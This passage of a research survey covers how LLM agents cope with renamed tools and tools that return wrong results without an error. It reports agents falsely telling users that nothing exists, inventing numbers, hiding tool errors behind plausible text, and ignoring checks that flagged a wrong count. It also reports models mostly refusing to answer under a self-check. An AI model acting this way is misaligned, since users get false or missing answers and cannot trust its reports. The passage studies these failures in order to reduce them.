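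Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with drift alone but none with all three difficulties. Its other results suggest a completion rate of about 70% for the combination if the difficulties had acted independently. A likely reason for the gap is that drift forces an agent to search for tools, while a time window leaves it only ten steps to do so. The zero makes Sonnet 5 look worse than it was, because it solved 2.85 of the five tasks on average, more than the 2.35 solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 20% of its episodes.

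The best models coped well with random failures. Sonnet 5 repeated the call immediately after 72% of timeouts, while the small open model GPT-OSS 20B never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash eventually repeated only 19% of the calls that timed out but still completed 85% of the episodes, so models could succeed without repeating the call.

Drift was harder to recognise. Qwen 3.6 27B had learned that `fn_fc40` searches for files. After the names changed, the call returned an empty result, but the model kept calling it with different file patterns, reasoning that the file name might end in a number. An empty result could mean either a missing file or a changed tool, and the model tested only the first explanation. It averaged 3.67 calls per task to tools under their old names, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

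The 15 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two that learned hidden game rules well in *Learn2Play Bench*. No ScrambleToolBench results for them appear to have been published by early October 2026.

### Cycle tracing

When a familiar name turns out to belong to another tool, an agent can search the other 27 names at random, which takes 14 extra calls on average. Toh and colleagues describe a method called cycle tracing that takes fewer calls. It works because drift only reassigns names among the same tools. Each tool keeps its own output fields, so an agent that has used a tool before can recognise it under a new name.

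Suppose three tools exchange names:

| Name | Tool before | Tool after |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | Read a file | List jobs |
| `fn_b` | Ping a server | Read a file |
| `fn_c` | List jobs | Ping a server |

1. The agent wants to read a file, calls `fn_a` and gets a list of jobs.
2. It remembers that the job list used to be at `fn_c`. Since that tool has moved, `fn_c` must now belong to another one. The agent calls it and gets the result of a ping.
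3. The ping tool used to be at `fn_b`, so the agent calls `fn_b` and reads the file.

This took two extra calls, and the agent now knows all three new names. With seven tools in the cycle, it takes six. Every call goes to a name that is certain to have changed, whereas a name picked at random from the other 27 has only a 6 in 27 chance. An agent needs cycle tracing only if at least one of the four tools for its task has moved, and the probability of that is

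```
1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) = 0.71
```

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from *n*. The expected cost is therefore 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25 extra calls per task.

After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 23.7 actions per task beyond the five needed to solve it, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. These are 5.6 and 7.5 times the number expected with cycle tracing. The comparison is a little unfair because cycle tracing requires a complete map of the tools, and both models had successfully called only about 21 or 22 of the 28 by the end of the first task. They also needed more than five actions per task when nothing drifted. Subtracting the actions they used without drift leaves about 19 extra actions per task for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet 5, still more than four times the number expected with cycle tracing.

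Toh and colleagues also measured how often a model called the next name in the chain within three actions of discovering a change. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice, so it followed the chain occasionally at best.

These results partly support *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper which argues that current agents explore only by varying how they sample from a fixed distribution, whereas a curious agent would keep a model of its surroundings, improve it and use it to choose actions. The agents in ScrambleToolBench did learn a map of the tools. When the tools didn't change, Gemini's actions per task fell from 16.5 in the second task to 5.7 in the fifth. But after a change, Gemini didn't use the map to decide where to look next.

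Cycle tracing has little direct use with real services because they seldom swap names among existing tools. A renamed tool usually gets a name that no tool had before, and a retired tool leaves no chain to follow.

### More reasoning and memory

More reasoning made the models much more successful without improving their search method. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate with drift rose from 10% to 90%, and Sonnet 5's rose from 60% to 100%. In the episodes they failed at low effort, Gemini always gave up early and Sonnet 5 always ran out of actions. At high effort, Sonnet 5 made fewer calls to names it had already explored (131.7 on average, down from 164.2), but it followed the chain about 14% of the time at both levels.

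Toh and colleagues describe this as more brute-force search that uses more tokens, but their figures don't show the increase. Under drift, Gemini used 3,332 to 3,382 tokens per solved task at every level of effort. Sonnet 5's use fell from 13,274 at low effort to 11,652 at high effort because it used fewer tokens on failed episodes.

The researchers also gave four models a memory for recording what each tool does and the steps for each type of task. A program showed these notes to the model at every step. On average, completion rose by 14 percentage points with drift and by 9 with all three difficulties. With all three, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from completing 4 of 20 episodes to completing 10.

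Gemini didn't learn to trace the cycle with memory either. It called the next name in the chain 12.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 10.9% expected by chance. With memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more episodes under drift but also made slightly more calls to outdated names, possibly because it hadn't corrected its notes.

### Seeing information without using it

A well-chosen trial call helps only if the agent uses the response. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they find by placing complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command whose help text said it "returns the complete solution to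 this task". The table shows the range for three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the file or command (%) | Runs in which it opened or ran it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | 91–100 | 0.3–6 |

The agents might have suspected a trap. To check, the researchers had a model read what two of the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use, and it found no cases where they suspected one. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7 didn't mention the command in 99.6% of these cases. A model's written reasoning can leave things out, so this doesn't fully rule out distrust.

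The agents could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b normally opened or ran the file in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when the agent was asked, as soon as it found the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% when the task included an instruction to run the file.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. More reasoning hardly helped on AppWorld. Giving the agent a dedicated editing tool made it less likely to use the solution, even though the agent solved more tasks. Making the model's output more random had no effect, which fits the argument in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. Three ways of training models to notice such information also failed.

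GLM-4.7 used about 63% of the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench, so that benchmark doesn't support Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore most of the solutions they find even under the best conditions. A planted solution is also an odd test, since an agent could reasonably prefer to do its own work, although few gave that reason. The study covers only GLM, gpt-oss and Command A models, not the strongest models of 2026.

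The AppWorld result is the most relevant to tools because the agents overlooked a line in a list of commands they had asked to see. An agent that reads back "Security Review" could overlook an empty `guests` field in the same way, especially if it is only checking that the meeting exists. Asking it to compare every stored field with the request would give it a reason to check `guests`.

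## Tools that return wrong results without an error

Silent failures are especially hard to notice in tools that supply information, because the agent usually doesn't know the right answer in advance and has little to compare the result with. An agent that reads back a calendar event it created, by contrast, knows what the event should contain.

### Forms of silent failure

The table shows five ways in which a calendar tool that can search for events might return a wrong result without an error.

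| Form | What happens | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty result for a misunderstood query | The agent searches for the status `cancelled`, but the service spells it `canceled` | No events |
| Dropped filter | The agent writes a date range in the wrong format, and the service ignores it | Events from every date |
| Reinterpreted value | The agent writes 3 April as `03/04`, and the service reads the month first | Events on 4 March |
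| Partial data | 250 events match, but the service returns at most 100 | 100 events and no sign that there are more |
| Plausible wrong value | The service returns an old copy of an event that someone has since moved | The right event at the wrong time |

A model can avoid an empty result, a dropped filter or a reinterpreted value by writing the call differently, but a tool can return partial data or wrong values even when the call is correct.

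A response without an error doesn't show whether the tool has changed. If an agent searches for `cancelled` events and gets an empty list, there may be no cancelled events, the service may always have used the spelling `canceled`, or it may have switched to that spelling last week.

The difference between a permanent quirk and a change in the tool still matters, because an agent can learn a quirk once and record it, while a change makes its existing notes wrong. To tell them apart, the agent needs evidence from another time, such as a saved response to the same call. After many successful calls, an agent may also be less inclined to suspect a change.

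The studies below either tested services at one point in time or introduced faults on purpose. They show how agents deal with silent failures, but not how often a change to a tool causes one.

### Three calls to expose a dropped filter

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial web services for silent failures. The researchers reached the services through Monid, a company whose single gateway gives customers access to many vendors' APIs. Several of the researchers work for Monid.

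One of the services searches for people by seniority and by the size of their employer. It expects a comma between the two ends of a size range. Four calls to it returned these results, all with the success code 200:

| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | No range | 160,884 |

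The service didn't recognise `vice_president`, so it found nobody. It ignored the range written with a hyphen and returned 160,884 people, the same number as without a range. An empty result might make an agent suspicious, but the second result looks like a successful search.

To detect such failures automatically, Li and colleagues compared three calls that differ in only one parameter. Call A gives the parameter a valid value, call B gives it an altered value, and call C leaves it out. Two results count as the same if they have the same number of records and the same first five records.

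| Result of call B | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| An error | The service or the gateway rejected the altered value |
| The same as A | The service understood the altered value |
| Empty, although A isn't | The service misunderstood the value |
| The same as C | The service dropped the parameter |
| Anything else | The service reinterpreted the value |

In the people search, the three calls used `51,200`, `51-200` and no range. The second and third returned the same results, so the service dropped `51-200`. This comparison comes from metamorphic testing, in which a tester who doesn't know the right answer to any one call checks whether the answers to related calls differ as they should.

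Results from live services can change during the comparison. One query returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so Li and colleagues sent call C twice to measure how much the results varied by themselves. Another vendor responded to too many requests with a plain 400 error, which looks like a rejected value, so they repeated every rejected call before counting it. They also left out the 42 parameters for which A and C gave the same result, because the comparison could not reveal a dropped filter. The service may always ignore some of these parameters, so the method probably misses some silent failures.

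The method also can't detect some of the silent failures in the table. If a service cuts off all its results at 100 records or returns old data, it does so in all three calls, so the comparison shows nothing unusual.

### Constraints that a program can check

Li and colleagues wanted to know which parameters fail silently. They suspected it depends on where the API's owner states the constraints on a parameter's values. A program can check a constraint in the schema, but not one written only in the text of the description.

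One study examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and only 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check. In 40.1% of the API descriptions, the text stated at least one constraint that was missing from the schema.

These figures overstate the problem, because many parameters, such as a person's name, need no constraint, and the count ignores declared types, which a program can also check. At most 2.4% of the public parameters had a constraint that appeared only in the text. But the problem may be worse in descriptions written for agents. Lists of allowed values that appeared only in the text were eight times as common on Monid as in the public documents. Li and colleagues suggest this is because people write such descriptions by hand, while programs generate many of the public ones from source code.

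They then made 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The alterations imitated mistakes that a language model might make, such as using a synonym, a capital letter, a plural or a hyphen in place of a comma. The services understood 47 of these calls anyway. The others had these results:

| Where the constraint was | Error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema | 111 | 0 |
| Only in the text | 17 | 44 |

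The contrast is little evidence of how the vendors' own servers treat bad values, because Monid's gateway produced 110 of the 111 errors in the first row. The gateway checks each call against the schema before passing it on, so those 110 calls never reached the vendors. The result shows that a program catches violations of the rules it has been given and lets the rest through. An agent that calls a vendor directly might not get the same errors.

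The gateway's error messages were also more informative than the vendors'. All 113 gateway rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the allowed values, which is close to the most useful kind of error message described earlier. All 14 vendor rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

Li and colleagues conclude that the form of the constraint predicts silent failure but the vendor doesn't. Their data support the claim about form better than the claim about vendors, because only four vendors appear in both rows of the table. The services also weren't a random sample, since all were read-only and cost at most two cents per call.

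Li and colleagues acknowledge their tie to Monid and argue that the findings reflect badly on its vendors and don't favour the company. But almost all the helpful error messages came from Monid's gateway, which is an argument for the kind of product it sells. The researchers did publish an ID for every call so others can check the results.

### What agents do with an empty result

Li and colleagues gave 12 models everyday requests, such as finding people who work in human resources, that avoided the vendors' terms. In the people search, the description of the `department` parameter gave one of the 18 accepted values, `executive`, as an example. The models made 88 calls with this parameter, and the service accepted none of the values they chose.

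The models did much better when the description listed the accepted values, even though the schema didn't. They chose a wrong value in only 9 of 178 calls. They also had no trouble with a language parameter with no documented values, because they all used standard codes such as `en` and `fr`. A missing list mainly causes errors when the model can't guess the accepted values.

The researchers then let agents continue past the first call, for up to four turns, and answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried a different value in 11 of these (12%), and none of the new values worked. One agent looking for security staff tried `information_security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`. The service lists them under `it`, which an agent is unlikely to find by trying synonyms.

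In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed. One agent answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In another 12%, the agent made up a number. When the same agents searched with values the service accepted, they didn't claim that no such people existed, so the empty result probably caused the false answers.

The 12% includes only agents that tried again, so it understates how many had doubts. Most answers included some caution, and one suggested that the department filter might need a different value. That agent could have tested its suggestion with one more call, but it left that to the user, who knew less about the tool.

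Trying again can also replace one silent failure with another. One agent that was looking for engineers removed the department filter and got 42,619,384 people across all departments. If it had reported that number, the user could not have known that it wasn't a count of engineers.

Adding the accepted values to the schema cut failed `department` calls from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Most of this improvement must have come from showing the model the list, because across all tests with such lists, only 3 of 395 calls used an unlisted value.

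However, a call that returns people may still return the wrong ones. Li and colleagues had to find the accepted departments by guessing, and their list includes `it`, `product` and `research` but nothing for engineering. An agent asked to find engineers would have to choose one of these, and the user might get a list of IT support staff.

Li and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in a car search. The description listed the possible conditions as "used or new", but the service also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When the user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 calls and got 21 plausible results. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade, because the agent weakens the request to fit the values it has been given. The three-call comparison can't detect the problem because the service executes the call correctly. Adding `cpo` to the schema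 fixed the mistake.

Many experiments on tool use can't reveal failures like these. The simulated services in StableToolBench, for example, build their responses from the documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service ignores ranges written with a hyphen.

### How often models notice a wrong value

Research on this question began with *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which gave five models simple arithmetic problems along with a calculator's answer. The answer was sometimes wrong, with a different digit or a reversed sign, for example. Models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. Accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower than the models' best results without the tool.

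With step-by-step reasoning, a warning that the tool could make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly without any warning. The warning made the smaller models reject many correct answers.

Arithmetic is an easy case because a model can work out the answer itself. It can't do that for the number of vice presidents in a database, so it can only check whether the result fits what else it knows.

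*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each faulty run, one call either failed with an error or returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number 20 to 60% too high or too low, or a list with an item missing. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

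Agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked correctly, so some of their reactions to wrong values may have been correct by chance. The type of explicit error made almost no difference, with rates for a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter within half a percentage point of each other.

Other studies found much lower rates, largely because they counted different things.

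| Study | What counts as noticing | Silent failures noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The agent's next message treats the result as a problem | 58.8% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE* | The agent identifies the problem and does something about it | 21–34%, depending on the model |
| Li and colleagues | The agent tries a different value | 12% |

The faults also differ in that some of Kraishan's wrong values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, contradicted information the agent already had, whereas an empty search result contradicts nothing.

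It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems less often, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, however, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that the share of false answers after a fault rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents couldn't write out their reasoning. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kraishan compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning.

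Warnings have also had mixed results. Kraishan asked two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and this had no measurable effect. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a longer warning that described possible faults and ways to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25% on tasks where a tool returned a wrong result once. The paper used this warning only in tasks with a fault, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms it would cause when the tools work.

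Even with the warning, agents recovered from silent faults less often than from explicit errors, by an average of 37 percentage points. Using larger models may not be enough to solve this. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in ordinary task success but only a 4.9-point gain in the fault recovery rate.

### From noticing to a correct answer

An agent that notices a wrong value still has to find the right one and use it. Zhang and colleagues separated these steps in an experiment based on nine e-commerce workflows. They stopped a recorded task partway through and gave ten models three versions of its history. In one version the last important value was correct, in another it was wrong but plausible, and in the third the call had visibly failed. The histories were otherwise identical, so any differences in the models' behavior between versions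 came from that one change.

The models completed 72–83% of the tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51–56% when it visibly failed, and 28–40% when it returned the wrong value. They were worst at noticing wrong categories. In the researchers' example of how such an error might arise, an update makes a profile tool label a fan of local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video he watched mentioned it. The label looks reasonable unless the agent compares it with the other videos he watches.

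When agents noticed the wrong value, they completed 65.5% of the tasks if they called the original tool again and 38.7% if they didn't. Some agents obtained the correct information and then replaced it with a guess. Adding a step in which the agent questioned every result made it notice more wrong values and repeat more calls, but improved task success only slightly. A program can also recheck results while the agent runs. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a guard that does this and then warns the model.

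Calling the tool again worked in this experiment because the correct responses had been recorded. If a tool has permanently changed, a repeated call will return the same wrong value, and the agreement could make the agent more confident in that value.

A wrong value that the agent doesn't notice can also spread to later calls. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports that when agents made further calls after a silent failure, they reused the wrong value in 42.2% of cases, but they never reused an error message this way.

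### Partial data

Kaynar and colleagues compared three tool failures at the same point in each task: partial data, a valid but empty result, and a message denying access. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. The table shows the outcomes in percent, averaged over four models.

| Tool's response | Correct answer | False answer stated as fact | No answer or admitted failure |
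|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Access denied | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

The agents could always find the data another way, but those that received partial data often had no reason to look. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, although the agent correctly added the numbers it had and invented none.

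In the main experiment, telling agents not to make things up reduced false answers across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. This may be because the agents didn't detect that rows were missing, so they had no sign that their answers were false.

A tool can return partial data even when nothing has broken or changed. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biological and medical databases that agents can use through a collection called ToolUniverse, and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in a database's API and 25 in the wrapper around it. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

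For example, AMPSphere, a database of substances that may kill microbes, shows each substance's predicted activity on its website but omits it from its API. The API of the genetics database ClinVar indicates which submissions count towards the overall classification of a genetic variant, but the wrapper discards that field. An agent using either tool gets a normal response and can't tell that anything is missing. The 91 cases don't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers looked for likely problems in the documentation and then tested those.

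The model can also hide a failure from the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which had about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. In the kind Wu considers most dangerous, a tool reported an error and the model turned it into plausible text for the user.

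## Checks that reveal a silent change

To catch a silent change, an agent or its developer needs something to compare the tool's response with. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A wrong response can look exactly like a correct one.
2. When it does, nothing in the response shows that it is wrong, however carefully a model reads it.
3. The evidence therefore has to come from a second source, such as the responses to related calls, an answer stored earlier or an independent record of the same facts.

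The first step of the argument is true of many wrong responses but not all. The people search that Li and colleagues tested returns the same empty list whether nobody matches or the service misinterpreted the query. But if a search for April events returns one from May, the response contradicts the request. *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, by Segura, Parejo and colleagues, describes a YouTube search that reported 14 results but returned none. A program can catch such contradictions without a second source, so the argument applies only to responses that are consistent with themselves and with the request.

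### The model's own knowledge

One objection to the third step is that the model may already know the answer. Sun and colleagues point out that a person can expect 120 × 131 to end in zero without working it out. In their test with a broken calculator, other errors sharply reduced the accuracy of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, but a reversed sign did not.

A model can check a tool's result against what it already knows, but models often don't. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave agents corrupted tool results. One group of models could answer 85.2–93.6% of the questions without a tool, yet they adopted the corrupted result on 49.1–60.2% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

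A model has no prior knowledge of live data, such as today's calendar. Its knowledge of a tool's behaviour also predates any recent change, so it may assume the old behaviour is still correct.

### Relations between calls

The three-call comparison that exposed dropped filters relied on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the responses to related calls should compare. Segura and colleagues used another when they searched Spotify for albums matching "redhouse" and got a total of 21 results. The same search with more results per page gave a total of 27. The page size shouldn't affect the total, so at least one response was wrong. Spotify's developers traced the fault to the unintended side effects of an earlier fix, so this was a real silent change.

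Segura and colleagues describe six patterns that such relations follow in web APIs:

| Pattern | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Sorting by date or by title returns the same events |
| Equality | Leaving out the page size gives the same result as stating the default |
| Subset | The events of the first week of April are among those of April |
| Disjoint | No event starts in both April and May |
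| Complete | Events with guests and events without guests make up all events |
| Difference | Two events created with different titles differ only in the title and the ID |

The complete pattern leads to a simple count check:

```
records that meet a condition + records that do not = all records
```

Suppose a calendar has 90 events in April, of which 12 have the status `cancelled` and 9 have the status `cancelled_by_guest`. The agent makes a call to count the events with the status `cancelled`, and a program makes the other two calls.

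| What the service does | `cancelled` | Not `cancelled` | All in April | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 12 | 78 | 90 | Passes |
| Ignores the status filter | 90 | 90 | 90 | Fails, because 90 + 90 is 180 |
| Matches only the beginning of the status | 21 | 69 | 90 | Passes, although 21 is wrong |

The check misses the last fault because the service applies the same wrong rule to both halves. Detecting that fault requires an independent record, such as an exported copy of the calendar in which somebody can count the events.

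The check can also fail when the service works as intended. If five April events have no status, a database may leave them out of both the `cancelled` and the not `cancelled` counts, so the sum comes to 85. Some totals are estimates. One YouTube search reported 3,899 results but returned 16, and YouTube's documentation now describes the reported total as approximate. Data can also change between calls, so Segura and colleagues repeated every failed test and counted only the failures that happened again.

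To test such relations, they introduced 317 faults into four web APIs written by students, and the relations exposed 302. Eight of the 15 missed faults affected every call in the same way, for example by changing how an API generated random IDs. The other seven made an API return either nothing or everything, whatever the request. In the APIs of Spotify and YouTube, the method revealed 11 problems, and developers or other users confirmed ten.

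Somebody has to write these relations for each tool. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) used language models to write them for two APIs. The models produced working tests, but the paper reports that many API tests stop at a crash or a mismatch with the API's description before they can check the relation.

### Applying the count check while an agent works

SilentGuard, the guard in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, runs such checks in the client. For a query that counts records, it works like this:

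1. For each condition in the query, the client sends two more queries, one without the condition and one with the condition reversed. A query with three conditions therefore needs six extra calls.
2. If the counts add up, the agent receives the result.
3. If they don't, the client repeats the original call and checks it again.
4. If the check fails a second time, the client removes the count from the response. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it replies that the count cannot be determined.

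The count check follows from what a filter means, so SilentGuard doesn't have to learn it. It learns weaker rules, such as that a price is always positive or that one date comes before another, from responses recorded while the tool was working. If a rule held in all *n* recorded examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). It withholds a result that breaks the rule only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. No learned rule in the tests had that many, so breaking one led only to a warning.

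The main test used a catalogue of 400 invented records, so no model could know the counts from training. Agents had to find how many records met two or three conditions. The researchers introduced six kinds of fault, all of which returned a success code and recurred on every call. The table gives the share of wrong answers under these faults, averaged over seven open models.

| Protection | Wrong answers (%) |
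|---|---|
| None | 74.0 |
| A judge model without the extra counts advises the agent | 71.7 |
| A judge model without the extra counts, and the client blocks what it flags | 70.8 |
| A judge model with the extra counts advises the agent | 71.2 |
| A judge model with the extra counts, and the client blocks what it flags | 6.1 |
| A warning when the count check fails | 70.1 |
| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 |
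| SilentGuard | 1.7 |

Without the extra counts, the judge received only the task, the query and the response. A wrong count looks like any other number, so the judge had no basis for rejecting it, and blocking what it flagged hardly helped. This strongly supports the second step of the argument.

The results also show that a second source isn't enough if the agent can ignore it. With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents reported the count anyway in 77.4% of those flagged runs. Letting agents give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

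Newer commercial models had the same weakness. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 59.0–89.4% of faulty runs without protection and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. When these models had to run the count check themselves, they rarely gave a wrong answer, but their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The researchers suspect the models mostly refused to answer. These runs took place on a company's internal platform, and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

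### Fewer wrong answers, not more right ones

SilentGuard protects the user by withholding answers. In 95.8% of cases under the six faults, agents using it said that the count could not be determined. Their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some correct counts were lost because one fault affected only queries with a reversed condition, which made the check fail even though the original count could be right.

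This tradeoff depends on how often the tool fails. The researchers combined their results with and without faults to estimate performance if a quarter of the tasks were faulty. SilentGuard would answer 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. An unprotected agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% of its answers wrong. Out of 100 tasks, SilentGuard would give about 65 right answers and two wrong ones, compared with 68 right and 22 wrong without it.

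The researchers also tried to recover the right count by calculating it from other queries. This repair method worked in 57.3% of runs with the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks without a model. The repair method returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, 49 of which it had marked as verified. SilentGuard returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones, and withheld the rest. All 53 wrong counts came from faults that the count check can't detect.

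Agents did recover in a test on nine public research databases. The researchers gave them documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and the services silently ignored the wrong name. SilentGuard raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%, mainly because the client compared each call with the API's published list of parameters and rejected the unknown name, which turned the silent failure into an explicit error. The count check contributed little. Comparing calls with the published list works only while that list is correct. When the documentation instead gave a wrong date format for a valid parameter, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right.

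### Repeated test calls

Some changes leave every relation between calls intact. If a calendar tool changes weekday 0 from Monday to Sunday, the events on day 0 and on other days still add up to the total number of events. Comparing new results with a stored answer can reveal this change. A developer could put one event on Monday, 5 October 2026 in a spare calendar, record that a search for weekday 0 finds it, and repeat the search every morning. After the change, the search would find nothing.

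How many such test calls a developer needs depends on how many inputs the change affects. If it affects a share *q* of inputs, one randomly chosen call misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent calls all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probability of catching it is therefore

```
P(catch) = 1 − (1 − q)^n
```

For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 59 calls give a 95% chance of catching it. The number rises quickly for rarer effects:

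| Share of inputs affected | Calls for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the developer draws the test calls at random from the inputs that matter. Fifty-nine searches for weekday 0 with different titles repeatedly test the weekday numbering but never test the time zone. If those calls miss a change today, the same calls will miss it tomorrow. New calls would improve the odds of catching it, but the developer needs to know the right answers to those too.

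The calls also have to return the same answer every time if the tool hasn't changed. If each call has a 2.8% chance of returning a different answer anyway, 59 calls have an 81% chance of producing at least one false alarm. This matters most when the tool is itself a language model.

### How ChatGPT changed in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. To separate a change from random variation, they also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions. The March version gave different answers in its two runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than random variation would explain.

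Overall scores can hide such changes. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A developer who stores only the score would miss most of these changes.

In the most widely discussed results, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version usually put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs but worse at following the instruction to return only code. A developer could fix this by stripping the marks, which wouldn't help if the model had lost the ability to program.

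One study found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between its March and June versions. The first version of the study had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, reports a test with 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version almost always answered that they were prime, and the June version almost always answered that they weren't. The reply concludes that the models' default guess had changed and that neither version could do the task.

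The 84.0% comes from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were prime, so the March model can't have been guessing "prime" every time. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The reply left out numbers with factors below 30, while the study included easy ones such as 16,450, which is even. The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. A test set for a calendar could mislead in the same way as an all-prime set if "accepted" were the right answer to every call.

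The study compared two dates, so it couldn't show when between them a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT 1,000 questions every day from March 2023, which narrows the time of a change to about a day.

Developers could choose between the March and June versions by name until OpenAI retired the older one. They lose that choice when a provider updates a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also notes that none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected. For a tool that always gives the same answer to the same call, the formula gives that figure. If 59 random test calls all return their stored answers,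 a developer can be 95% confident that any change affects less than about 5% of inputs.

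## Keeping tool knowledge, and noticing when it is out of date

An agent that keeps what it has learned about how a tool behaves can avoid repeating its trial calls. Where it keeps this knowledge affects how long the knowledge lasts and how easily someone can correct it after the tool changes.

### Places to keep tool knowledge

| Place | What it might hold about the calendar | How to correct it |
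|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Every earlier call and response | Start a new conversation, or have the client remove or replace the old calls |
| Notes | A file with the line "participants go in `attendees`" | Edit the line |
| Retrieved records | Many saved entries, of which a program shows the few that best match the request | Edit or delete every affected entry, or rank old entries lower |
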